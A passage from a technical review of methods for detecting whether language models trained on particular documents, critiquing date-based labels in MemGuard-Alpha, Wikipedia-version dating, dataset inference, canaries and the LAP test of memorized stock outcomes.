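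*Reading or Remembering?* concludes that on these documents the scores track era and document type rather than membership. The evidence that era and type affect the scores is strong, but the evidence that membership has no effect is much weaker because the comparison that could have detected a membership effect was small.

### MemGuard-Alpha and labels made from dates

Roy and colleagues designed MemGuard-Alpha to detect when a language model's stock forecast came from memory and to remove that forecast before it could influence a portfolio. They wrote 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies, with dates from January 2019 to June 2024, and ran them on seven models. They scored the resulting 299,600 prompt-model pairs with average loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and a reference model.

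A prompt counted as in-sample for a model if it was dated before the model's cutoff. The cutoffs used were October 2019 for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, September 2023 for TinyLlama, October 2023 for Microsoft's Phi-2, and March 2024 for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

The first version of the paper presented the system as a success. The average composite scores of in-sample and out-of-sample prompts differed by 18.57 standard deviations, and filtering reportedly raised the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which compares return with volatility, from 2.76 to 4.11. Roy and colleagues reverse that conclusion in the corrected version. They had charged trading costs to the unfiltered portfolio but not to the filtered one, and had treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days. After correction and with more dates, the ratios were 0.22 without filtering and at most 0.37 with it,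 while simply leaving out the weakest model gave 0.38.

The 18.57 came from a different mistake, which anyone who uses dates as labels could repeat. The composite combined the five membership scores with a sixth input that measured how far the prompt's date lay before the model's cutoff:

τ = (c − t) / 1825, limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here c is the cutoff, t is the date in the prompt, and 1,825 days is five years. A prompt dated January 15, 2021 is 959 days before a cutoff of September 1, 2023, so τ is about 0.53. τ is negative for a prompt dated after the cutoff.

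The label "in-sample" means that t is earlier than c, or equivalently that τ is positive, so the composite's sixth input, τ, determines the label. The composite had an AUC of 1.000, but so did τ alone, and replacing the five membership scores with random numbers would not have changed the composite's AUC. The fitted weight on τ was 62.19, while none of the five scores had a weight larger than 0.42 in either direction.

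This circularity is separate from the date confound, which careful matching can reduce. The circularity comes from using the cutoff to compute both the label and the prediction, so it would remain even if the language of financial news had never changed. It can also undermine methods that use the score. MemGuard-Alpha labeled a model "tainted" if its composite score was above the median and "clean" otherwise. The weight on τ was so large that 35% of the scores rounded to exactly 1. The median was 1 for 56.7% of company-date pairs, so no model could exceed it and the filter removed nothing for those pairs.

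### Recognizing the model instead of the training data

Without τ, the five membership scores together still reached an AUC of 0.895. When Roy and colleagues kept all the prompts from each calendar quarter together, so that no date appeared in both the training and the test data, the AUC was 0.868. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of in-sample prompts detected fell from 18.7% to 2.6%.

Knowing only which model is being tested is enough to match the AUC of 0.868, without any scores. Only 14.5% of the prompts predated GPT-2's assumed cutoff, compared with about 84% for TinyLlama, 85% for Phi-2 and 92% for Qwen2.5. Ranking all 299,600 combinations of prompt and model by these percentages, without seeing any prompt or its date, gives an AUC of about 0.88.

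The membership scores can indicate which model produced them, because newer and larger models predict almost everything better. The larger Qwen2.5 model had an average loss of 3.11 even on prompts dated after its cutoff, while the smallest GPT-2 averaged 5.06 on prompts dated before its own cutoff. A low loss therefore suggests that the score came from Qwen2.5, and nearly all of Qwen2.5's prompts are labeled "in-sample".

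To remove differences between dates, the researchers compared all seven models on each of the 33,300 prompts that were in-sample for some models and out-of-sample for others. As described earlier, the raw scores seemed to work very well in this test until the researchers rescaled them. The raw AUCs were 0.99 for average loss and for zlib, 0.86 for Min-K%++, and 0.64 to 0.67 for Min-K% and the reference model.

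For a prompt from 2021, this comparison is between the four newer models and the three GPT-2 models. The newer models' average losses on in-sample prompts were between 2.9 and 4.2, and GPT-2's on out-of-sample prompts were between 4.8 and 5.2. The newer model had the lower loss in all 12 pairs. The result would be much the same for a sentence that none of the seven models had trained on.

Roy and colleagues rescaled the scores in three ways: converting them to standard deviations from the model's average, replacing them with ranks, and subtracting the model's average for that type of prompt. All three brought the average AUC down to about 0.5, which the researchers interpreted as chance.

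This clearly shows that the raw result depended on which model was tested, but it is weaker evidence that training left no trace. Suppose that a date inside a model's training period raises its score by one unit. About 92% of Qwen2.5's prompts are in-sample, so its average already includes 0.92 of that unit, and an in-sample prompt scores only 0.08 above that average. An out-of-sample prompt on GPT-2 scores about 0.15 below GPT-2's average. Subtracting each model's average therefore reduces a one-unit difference between the two models to less than a quarter of a unit. Agreement among the three methods does not add much evidence, because ranking scores within a model also removes that model's usual level.

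### Prompts dated close to the cutoff

The researchers also tested each model separately, so that differences between models could not affect the results. They trained a classifier on a model's scores from some calendar quarters and used it to predict the labels in others. The classifier scored below 0.5 for five of the seven models. It reached 0.93 for TinyLlama, the only result that looked like real detection. Removing a gradual trend over time from TinyLlama's scores lowered this to 0.73.

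They then narrowed the range of dates around TinyLlama's assumed cutoff:

| Prompts used | AUC for TinyLlama |
|---|---|
| All dates | 0.93 |
| Within 12 months of the cutoff | 0.79 |
| Within nine months | 0.72 |
| Within six months | 0.43 |
| Within three months | 0.38 |

The reasoning is similar to that behind regression discontinuity. Language changes little in three months, but a real cutoff should still separate prompts inside the training period from those outside it. A gap caused by training should therefore remain in the narrow window, while one caused by slow change in language should disappear. The gap did disappear, and Phi-2's AUC similarly fell from 0.65 to 0.15. Roy and colleagues concluded that the scores followed time and not memorization.

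This argument depends on the cutoff date being right, and for TinyLlama it almost certainly isn't. According to TinyLlama's model page, training started on September 1, 2023, and the data came from two existing collections, SlimPajama for general text and StarCoder for code. SlimPajama is a cleaned version of RedPajama, which Willison (2023) had already described that spring in a blog post, *17th April 2023*, so RedPajama's text must end by then.

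A window of three months on either side of September runs from June to December 2023, and TinyLlama's general text covers none of it. The chat version that Roy and colleagues used was also trained on conversations, but these are unlikely to have added much news about share prices. The AUC of 0.38 therefore compares two groups of dates that the training data probably didn't cover. In the 12-month window, about half of the earlier dates could fall within the training period. A real effect of training would also shrink as the window narrowed, so the pattern fits both explanations.

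Phi-2 has the same problem. Microsoft (2025) lists the model's training text as synthetic material from GPT-3.5 and web pages from the SlimPajama and RefinedWeb collections. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) dates the end of RefinedWeb's coverage to June 2023, about four months before Phi-2's assumed cutoff. Qwen2.5's assumed cutoff of March 2024 is hard to check because *Reading or Remembering?* lists the end date of the model's training text as undocumented.

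Roy and colleagues acknowledge that published cutoffs are approximate, but argue that small errors would hardly affect the results. That is reasonable for a comparison across five years, but a five-month error matters a lot when the window is only three months long.

The narrow windows also contain less information than the number of prompts suggests, because each side has only about 13 weekly dates, repeated for 50 companies. A classifier can easily learn a pattern from one quarter that reverses in the next, which may be why the AUCs fall well below 0.5 instead of staying near it.

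GPT-2 provides better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, but for a reason they didn't notice. According to OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, as quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, the training text includes no links created after December 2017. Every prompt was dated 2019 or later, so none fell within GPT-2's training period, and the prompts from before October 2019 should have looked just as unfamiliar as the later ones.

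Average loss was lower on the earlier prompts than on the later ones for all three GPT-2 models, by 0.19, 0.26 and 0.33 standard deviations from the smallest model to the largest. With tens of thousands of prompts, all three differences were highly significant. Training on text from the period can't explain them, because the models' training text ends in 2017. The dates in the prompts may explain them, since text up to 2017 probably contains more references to 2019 than to 2023. On these prompts, the larger models seem merely to have made sharper predictions about dates, though Roy and colleagues, even in the corrected version, take the increase with model size as a sign that larger models memorize more.

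### Text that nobody published

Whatever the right cutoffs are, the prompts are a poor test of whether a model has seen a document, because they come from three templates filled in with different companies and dates. One begins "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at", where AAPL is Apple's stock ticker. The other two mention investors reacting to news on a date and analysts' expectations as of that date.

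Few of these sentences are likely to appear anywhere in that exact form, so nearly all the prompts are strictly non-members for all seven models, whether their dates fall before or after the cutoff. A higher score would show at most that a model had trained on text about that company or period. The price template also stops just before the price, so a model that had memorized every closing price would not score higher on it.

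A fixed template keeps subject and style constant, unlike a set of Wikipedia articles from different years. But the text still contains the date, which is what differs between the two groups.

Roy and colleagues also scored 3,100 real sentences of financial news from before 2016. In the first version of their paper, they described these sentences as guaranteed to be memorized because they predated every model's cutoff. They later withdrew that description, since a sentence published before the cutoff isn't necessarily in a particular corpus. The old sentences had a lower loss than template prompts from April to June 2024 on the three GPT-2 models and Phi-2, as one would expect if the models had trained on them. They had a clearly higher loss on both Qwen2.5 models and a slightly higher one on TinyLlama. The difference in style could account for the results in either direction, because the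 old sentences are European news prose and the newer prompts are formulaic text about American shares.

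## Comparisons that separate exposure from date

Scoring versions of the same document from different dates keeps subject and style nearly constant. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dated Data* using Wikipedia, which keeps every past version of its articles.

### Successive versions of one article

One study collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, it computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every article, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. This assumes that all versions of an article would have about the same perplexity for a model with no exposure to it, so a dip shows which version the model has learned best.

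Cheng and colleagues ran the test on open models and compared the results with the training text. The date for OLMo comes from a later paper that reprints their estimates.

| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training text | Month of lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | March 2020, repeated three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| OLMo (first version) | Early 2023 | Early 2020 |
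| FalconRW | None (the developer excluded Wikipedia's site) | January 2020 |

They found two causes for the early dates. Common Crawl's archives contain a lot of old text, so an archive from 2023 can hold Wikipedia pages as they stood in 2016. Developers' deduplication also misses near-copies. For example, FalconRW's corpus has two copies of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their reference numbers. Both came from sites that republish Wikipedia. In RedPajama's corpus, more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions from before 2023.

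A second version of Pythia supports this explanation. Its developer trained it on a deduplicated Pile, which no longer had the three copies from March 2020. The sharp dip disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

RedPajama also shows why this method can't establish that a model has not seen later text. The model's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its scores were lowest for a month in 2019, nearly four years earlier. The lowest score indicates the version the model fits best, and many copies of an old version can outweigh one copy of a new one.

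The method gives even earlier dates for newer models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated it in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) on five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, all with a cutoff of December 2023. The estimates fell between September 2018 and November 2020. Over 13 models, the average error was 2.71 years. "Error" is a slightly unfair term, because Cheng and colleagues were estimating the date of one source rather than the whole corpus.

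van Adrichem and colleagues got closer with verb tense. They gave each model phrases such as "In 2019 there" and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was more likely to follow than "was" or "were". This was off by 0.85 years on average. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, the year moved from 2021 after the first stage of pretraining to 2023 after the second, which fits with the Federal Reserve documents stopping in 2022 in the first-stage text. But verb tense dates the corpus in general and can't show whether a model has seen a particular document.

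Scoring versions of one article doesn't fully remove the date confound, because editors add new names and events. The problem is worse in Cheng and colleagues' second collection of unrelated *New York Times* articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the models' web text ended, and Cheng and colleagues took this as the effective cutoff. The pandemic also began then, and would have made the news harder to predict for any model without text about it. They tested no model with a later cutoff on these articles, so it is hard to tell whether the rise came from the cutoff or the pandemic.

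### A jump at the cutoff

Economists use regression discontinuity to study rules with a sharp limit, such as an income level above which a household loses a benefit. Households just above and just below the limit are otherwise similar, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the benefit. For a language model, the auditor plots membership scores by document date, fits a smooth trend on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the trends at that date. This assumes that language and subject matter change gradually, while exposure stops abruptly.

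Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried a simple version on OpenLLaMA, whose training data ends in February 2023, by comparing arXiv papers from that month with papers from March. Their word-counting classifier scored an AUC of 0.534, down from 0.69 on papers from a wider range of dates, so the narrow window had removed most of the date confound. But the membership inference attacks also performed close to chance.

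That isn't surprising if the model saw each paper about once. By the earlier estimate, Min-K% would need roughly 1,300 documents from each month to detect training reliably. If the developer had included only half of February's papers, the average gap would halve and the test would need four times as many documents, about 5,200 from each month. This is feasible for arXiv, where researchers post more than 10,000 papers a month, but not for the Federal Reserve, which publishes about 16 statements and sets of minutes a year.

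The date also has to match when the source was collected. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, imagine that OpenAI collected the *New York Times* in 2022 for a model with a cutoff of April 2023. Articles from March and May 2023 would both be non-members, so their scores would show no jump between the two months, even though the model had trained on thousands of older articles. They add that documents from just before a cutoff have had little time to spread across the web, so a model is less likely to have memorized them.

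An auditor who doesn't know the date could test every month for a jump. With 60 months and a 5% false alarm rate for each, about three months would show a jump by chance. Real jumps can also have other causes, such as a publisher's redesign.

### Subtracting a reference model's gap

Instead of choosing documents that are close in date, an auditor can estimate how much of the gap comes from date and subtract it. This takes a reference model that has trained on text from neither period. Suppose the average log-probabilities per token are:

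| Model | Documents before the cutoff | Documents after the cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | −2.0 | −2.6 | 0.6 |
| Reference model | −2.3 | −2.8 | 0.5 |

The reference model has seen neither group, so its gap of 0.5 can't come from exposure. If date affects both models equally, it accounts for 0.5 of the tested model's gap of 0.6, and at most 0.1 is exposure:

(−2.0 − (−2.6)) − (−2.3 − (−2.8)) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

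Even that 0.1 may mostly reflect familiarity with the period rather than exposure to the documents themselves. The tested model has also trained on other texts from the earlier period, which gives it information about the people and events in the earlier documents that the reference model lacks. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on other papers raised a paper's score more than training on the paper itself did.

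This calculation is a difference-in-differences, another method from economics. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, apply it to two checkpoints of one model, saved before and after the model trained on a particular batch of text:

effect of training = (change in score on the batch) − (change in score on held-out text)

The method used by Lesci and colleagues assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, scores for the batch and the held-out text would have changed by the same amount. This is reasonable if both are random samples of one corpus, but much less so if they are documents from before and after a cutoff, because the rest of the training improves scores more for the earlier documents. The method also requires the checkpoints and the order of the training data, which few developers publish.

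Even where the trends look parallel, the answer depends on the units. Here are the same predictions in perplexity:

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 7.4 | 13.5 | 6.1 |
| Reference model | 10.0 | 16.4 | 6.5 |

The reference model now has the larger gap, and the estimate of exposure is −0.4. The models and documents are unchanged, and there is no way to tell from the scores which units are right.

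Difficult text can also lower two models' log-probabilities by different amounts. Suppose the tested model's gap is 0.6 and the reference model's is 0.5. If the tested model's log-probability falls by 1.2 for every 1.0 the reference model's falls on documents neither has seen, date accounts for the whole 0.6. If it falls by only 0.8, date accounts for 0.4, and up to 0.2 could be due to exposure. An auditor can estimate this ratio from easy and hard documents of the same date that neither model could have trained on. Rescaling each model's scores by their own average, as Roy and colleagues did with MemGuard-Alpha, can remove some of the effect of exposure as well.

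Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a similar problem. Suppose the reference model's tokenizer produces 25% more tokens than the tested model's from the same text. Dividing the reference model's total log-probabilities by the tested model's token counts then gives −2.875 and −3.5 per token. That is a gap of 0.625, which again leaves no difference to attribute to exposure. Scoring per character instead of per token avoids this problem.

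The choice of reference model matters most when the tested model is limited to historical text. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, partly by whether they assign authentic period answers a higher probability than the alternatives. Models trained mainly on modern text could do worse than guessing because they assigned higher probabilities to modern wording. If a modern reference model scored texts from the 1940s 0.2 higher than texts from the 1920s, subtracting its gap of −0.2 from talkie's gap of 0.6 would give 0.8, so the correction would increase the date confound.

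A family of models with different cutoff dates offers better references. To test the 2015 model on documents from 2014 and 2016, an auditor could compare it with the 2013 model, which was trained on neither year and normally has the same design and tokenizer. The difference between their scores would still partly reflect the 2015 model's general familiarity with 2014.

### Unseen documents as controls

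Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, checked for a date effect without a second model. They replaced the older articles in WikiMIA with Wikipedia articles from the Pile's held-out text. The Pythia models had not trained on these or on WikiMIA's newer articles from 2023, so an attack that detected only training should have scored 0.5. Min-K% scored about 0.7, much the same as on the original WikiMIA.

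A negative control is a comparison in which the right answer is known to be "no difference". An auditor could run one alongside any real comparison, using old documents that the model can't have trained on, such as letters that an archive first put online after the model's release. If those letters also score above the later documents, age or style is producing a gap without training. Unseen old documents that resemble the ones under test are hard to find.

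Maini and colleagues' own method, dataset inference, makes such documents part of the test:

1. The owner of some documents supplies the published ones, which the model may have trained on, and similar ones that nobody has published, such as earlier drafts. The auditor splits each group in half.
2. The auditor computes 52 membership scores for the texts in the first halves and fits the weighted sum of scores that best separates published from unpublished texts.
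3. The auditor applies those weights to the second halves and tests whether the published texts look more like training data on average. A p-value below 0.1 counts as detection.

Using many scores helps because no single one worked on every kind of text. With 1,000 texts in each group, the method detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, often with p-values around 10⁻³⁰. It gave no false alarms when it compared one half of the held-out text with the other.

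Those p-values are suspiciously small. If the combined scores followed bell curves, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ from groups of 1,000 would imply an AUC of about 0.64, well above what single attacks achieve on most of the same text. Combining the scores may explain part of this. A slight difference between the Pile's held-out text and its training text could also contribute, and a check that compares held-out text only with other held-out text would not reveal it.

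The method is very sensitive to small differences between the groups. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled a single blogger's posts and divided them into three sets. They trained a Pythia model on one set and ran dataset inference on the other two, neither of which the model had seen. All five versions of the test gave a false positive for training, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the two sets apart, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59.

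Random shuffling probably failed here because each post supplied between five and 25 of the tested passages. Passages from one post share a subject, so a test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty in its result. The same would happen if a test used several excerpts from each central bank statement.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found similar false alarms with benchmarks. They tested whether OLMo 2 had trained on each benchmark's training questions, using the benchmark's test questions as the unseen group. Dataset inference correctly detected training on GSM8K, but at all three model sizes it also gave false positives for MMLU and DROP, whose training questions OLMo 2 had not trained on. Together, three methods for detecting whole datasets gave the right answer in 201 of 335 tests.

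Unpublished drafts are not ideal controls either. Zhang, Das and colleagues note that a final version is usually more polished than its drafts, and that publication changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the version with the other name, because the web is full of writing about Harry Potter. Some of that writing quotes the books, which counts as exposure to them, but a film review with no quotations would have the same effect.

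### Synthetic unseen text

Few owners have suitable drafts, so Zhao and colleagues generate the unseen text. They cut the documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a Llama 3 model on some of them to imitate their style. They then give the fine-tuned model the openings of the remaining passages and have it write new endings. The real endings serve as the suspect texts and the generated ones as the unseen texts. Both follow the same openings, so they match in subject and date.

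A small neural classifier could barely tell the generated endings from real ones (AUC 0.522), but it easily told GPT-4 paraphrases from the original texts (AUC 0.99). To correct for the remaining difference, Zhao and colleagues train one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the tested model's membership scores. If the second classifier separates real from generated text significantly better, they conclude that the model was trained on the real text.

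| Blog posts | AUC, text alone | AUC, text plus membership scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on them | 0.538 | 0.556 | 0.01 |
| Model did not train on them | 0.538 | 0.539 | 0.13 |

The method also gave the right answer for 16 parts of the Pile at a threshold of 0.05. The paper's text gives all p-values for unseen text as above 0.1, but its results list four between 0.06 and 0.09. Those four would be false alarms at the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues use.

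Membership scores can help to recognize generated text even if the tested model never trained on the real version, because generated text is usually more predictable than human writing and perplexity measures predictability. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by counting each score only in the direction that training would push it. Adding the scores still raised the AUC on unseen European Parliament text from 0.514 to 0.539.

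The generator also needs a lot of training text. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, Zarzecki and colleagues found that a text-only classifier could spot the generated endings, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.90. The test was right in only 12 of 32 cases. With the much larger sets that Zhao and colleagues had released, it was right in 23.

To check a cutoff, an auditor could apply this directly to the later documents and test whether the model ranks their real endings above invented ones of the same date. However, a real ending contains the true outcome and an invented one usually does not, so a model that had learned the outcome from other articles might rank the real ending higher without having seen the document. The model's having learned the outcome would still matter to someone running a forecasting study.

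### Markers planted before publication

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that no test on ordinary documents can have a known false positive rate for a commercial model. The rate depends on how that model would have scored the document without training on it, and other documents can't establish this. They suggest planting a random string in the document before publishing it:

1. The publisher lists many possible strings, such as 1,000 random ten-digit numbers, picks one at random, and puts it on the page, perhaps in a hidden part that only web crawlers read.
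2. After the model's release, an auditor computes the model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings in the same position and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the model has not seen the string, the string's rank is random, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the ten lowest. In general, if the k lowest ranks out of n count as evidence of exposure, the false positive rate is at most k/n. Date does not affect this rate, because the 999 unused strings have the same surroundings and date as the real one.

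Researchers call such strings canaries. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) gives the usual measure of how well a model has memorized a canary as log₂(n) − log₂(rank), where n is the number of strings compared and rank is the canary's position when they are ordered from lowest loss to highest. Among 1,024 strings, a canary scores 10 if it has the lowest loss and 1 if it ranks 512th.

A publisher can also combine the results from many documents. If 200 documents each have their own string and the model has seen none of them, the average rank should be close to the 50th percentile, with a standard error of about two percentage points. An average at or below the 45th percentile would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

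The drawback is that models hardly notice a string that appears only a few times. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested sequences that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The AUCs depended on how often each sequence appeared:

| Score | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
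| Reference model | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

LLaMA 2 was the reference model and had also generated the sequences, which may have affected its results. Either way, a string that appears once in one article is unlikely to be detected. A developer's software might also strip out hidden text or delete a string that repeats a thousand times. Newspapers that quote the article won't copy its hidden string, so the model could train on all the important sentences without training on the marker. It is also too late to plant a marker in a document that is already public.

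### Searching the corpus

If the developer publishes the training text, an auditor can search it for the document instead of using the model's scores, as in the searches for Federal Reserve wording in OLMo 2's corpus. The document's date can't create a false signal in this kind of search, but the search can still miss copies.

An exact search for a run of words misses any copy in which that run differs at all. In the two Qing dynasty articles, one sentence ends with reference 147 in one copy and 148 in the other, so a search that includes the number would find only one of them. Cheng and colleagues found another pair in the C4 web corpus that differed only in spaces and line breaks.

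Their own search allowed for such changes. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens, searched for the opening words of each Wikipedia article, and kept the ten best matches. They counted a match as a copy if changing at most 20% of its characters would turn it into some version of the article. This rule catches light edits but misses paraphrases and translations, and keeping only ten matches undercounts articles with hundreds of copies.

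The published text may also differ from what the model trained on. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, has about 5 trillion tokens, but its developer released a sample of only 600 billion. A document in the full corpus would have about a 12% chance of appearing in the sample, so its absence from the sample is very weak evidence that it was not in the corpus. Finding it in the sample doesn't prove that a Falcon model saw it either, because the models trained on a part of RefinedWeb that the developer has not specified.

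### What an outsider can run

| Comparison | What it needs besides the documents | Possible for an outsider on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Successive versions | Token probabilities for text the auditor supplies | Only if the service returns them |
| Jump at the cutoff | The same, and the right date for the source | Only if the service returns them |
| Reference subtraction | The same, and a suitable second model | Only if the service returns them |
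| Dataset inference | The same, and unseen text of the same kind and date | Only if the service returns them |
| Synthetic unseen text | The same, and enough text to train a generator | Only if the service returns them |
| Planted markers | The same, and control over publication | Only if the service returns them |
| Corpus search | The training text | No, the developer has to release it |

The difference-in-differences between checkpoints requires the developer's cooperation. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) treats as most realistic the case where an auditor has one deployed model and cannot train others. For commercial models, Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain the probabilities and run the test.

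An auditor who can see only a model's replies can still use a planted marker, though the test is weaker. The auditor gives the model the text that precedes the marker and checks whether it continues with the right ten-digit number, which a random guess would produce once in ten billion tries. Few models will have memorized a marker well enough to do this.

*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of dataset inference that also works from generated text alone. In tests on small open models, the method most often failed to detect training on arXiv papers. False alarms were most common for old books from Project Gutenberg, probably because their distinctive style looked like a sign of training.

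## Testing directly for knowledge of later events

An economist checking whether a model's stock forecasts are genuine cares more about whether the training data revealed how the price later moved than about whether it included a particular headline. The simplest test is to ask the model about the outcome, which can also detect knowledge that came from paraphrases and follow-up articles. But a correct answer may be a guess, and the model may reply "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly.

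### Lookahead Propensity

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, began with a membership score and later replaced it. In the first version, drafted in December 2025, they gave Llama 3.3 a prompt containing a news headline and computed a number they called Lookahead Propensity, or LAP, from the prompt's own tokens:

LAP = exp(average log-probability of the least likely 20% of tokens)

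This measure is the exponential of the Min-K% score. The paper uses it largely because of its average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, where the members are years older than the non-members. The paper also assumes that a model familiar with a headline has probably seen the market's reaction too.

The revision of June 2026, retitled *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, keeps the name LAP but asks about the outcome instead. The prompt contains only a company, its ticker and a date. In the paper's example, Bloomberg reported on July 28, 2020 that Kodak's shares had tripled on a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day they closed up another 318%. The question is whether Kodak's closing price on July 29 went up or down from the previous trading day, and the model must reply "up", "down" or "unknown". Llama 3.3 answers "up". The researchers read off the probability of each word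 and compute

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

The three probabilities add up to almost exactly 1, so LAP is about 1 − P(unknown). If the model gives 0.70 to "up", 0.05 to "down" and 0.25 to "unknown", LAP is 0.75. If "up" is correct, swapping the first two numbers would make the model favour the wrong answer but leave LAP at 0.75. LAP therefore measures how likely the model is to give an answer, not whether the answer is right.

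Gao and colleagues asked this question about 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. For about 42% of them, the model put nearly all the probability on "unknown", and for about 23%, LAP was at least 0.95. The yearly average LAP peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. The highest LAP was below 0.0001 across 7,806 questions about 2024, which is after Llama 3.3's reported cutoff.

They then tested whether the model uses what it remembers when it forecasts. Starting from Sarkar and Vafa's division of an outcome into a predictable part μ(X) and an unpredictable remainder ε, they write a contaminated forecast as

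μ̂ = μ(X) + γLε

where L is how much of the outcome the model has memorized, which they measure with LAP, and γ is how far that memory enters its forecasts. To detect γ, they gave Llama 3.3 each headline, coded its forecast F as +1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad, and fitted

next-day return = φF + ηLAP + δ(F × LAP) + company and date effects + error

A positive δ means the forecasts predict returns better on days when the model is more likely to answer the date-only question. The estimates were 0.141 for φ and 0.162 for δ, so a forecast one step higher was associated with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1.

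The coding of F affects whether the test can detect memorization. If the forecasts were numbers, as in the formula, a model that remembered everything would forecast each outcome exactly, and a regression of outcomes on forecasts would have a slope of 1. A forecast equal to μ(X), made without remembering the outcomes, also gives a slope of 1, so the test could miss complete memorization. With only three possible forecasts, the problem largely disappears, because getting the direction right more often makes the slope steeper.

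Volatility could also produce a positive δ, even if the model remembered nothing. LAP is highest for 2020, when share prices swung widely, and a headline that moves a share by 1% in a quiet year might move it by 3% in a volatile one. F would then predict larger returns on high-LAP days. The company and date effects don't remove this effect, because they absorb differences in average returns rather than in the size of price movements.

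Gao and colleagues repeated the regression on 2024 data and found that δ was no longer significant (t = 1.06). They took this as confirmation that memory had caused the earlier result. But LAP hardly varied in 2024, with a standard deviation of about one in a million, so the regression had almost nothing from which to estimate δ and would probably have found it insignificant whatever had caused the earlier result. The forecasts still predicted returns in 2024. One step in the forecast corresponded to a difference of 0.436 percentage points in returns, about twice the 0.21 for 2012 to 2023, so the model could extract useful information from headlines about events it had never seen.

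The best evidence of memory comes from a simpler check that compares the direction of the date-only answers with actual returns. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, each one-unit increase in P(up) − P(down) was associated with a return 0.306 points higher. The other half showed no detectable relationship. The prompt contained no news, and the date effects remove market-wide movements, so the model must have retained something about individual companies on individual days.

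The model didn't retain much, though. The paper's figures imply that daily returns have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so a typical movement is perhaps 2.5 to 3.5 points. If the model's confident answers were always right, each unit of P(up) − P(down) would correspond to a return of about that size. The actual figure is 0.306, roughly a tenth as much, which is consistent with being right about 55% of the time. The model was probably guessing on many of the days when it was almost certain to answer "up" or "down".

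In a second application, the questions were about whether a company's capital spending rose or fell in a given quarter. LAP was below 0.2 for 96.3% of them. The interaction between LAP and forecasts based on earnings calls was only just significant (t = 2.01), and it would again have been hard to detect after the cutoff because LAP was close to zero throughout that period.

### Does "unknown" mean ignorance?

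LAP depends on the model replying "unknown" when it doesn't know. Qian and colleagues tested this on their dated economic facts by offering every candidate answer twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, so a model that denied knowledge still had to choose a value. GPT-5, for instance, denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 but correctly guessed $55.51.

They measured accuracy with a separate question that offered only the values. The accuracy figures exclude nearly half of the numerical questions, because those could be answered by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing on the remaining questions would give an accuracy of about 27%.

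| Model | Facts it claimed to know | Accuracy on those facts | Accuracy on the other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 58% | 29% |

When Llama 3.3 answered that it didn't know something, its accuracy was little better than chance, so a low LAP may be reasonable evidence that this model lacks the knowledge. The same test on GPT-5 could miss most of what it has learned. On share prices, GPT-5 chose the right value 59% of the time but answered that it knew the value only 5% of the time.

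Llama 3.3 has the opposite problem. Although its knowledge of these facts ended in mid-2021, it went on claiming knowledge at more than half its usual rate for another seven quarters, until early 2023. The collapse in LAP after December 2023 may therefore show when the model stops being willing to answer rather than when its knowledge ends. (The comparison isn't exact, since a model could remember that a share rose on a particular day without remembering its closing price.)

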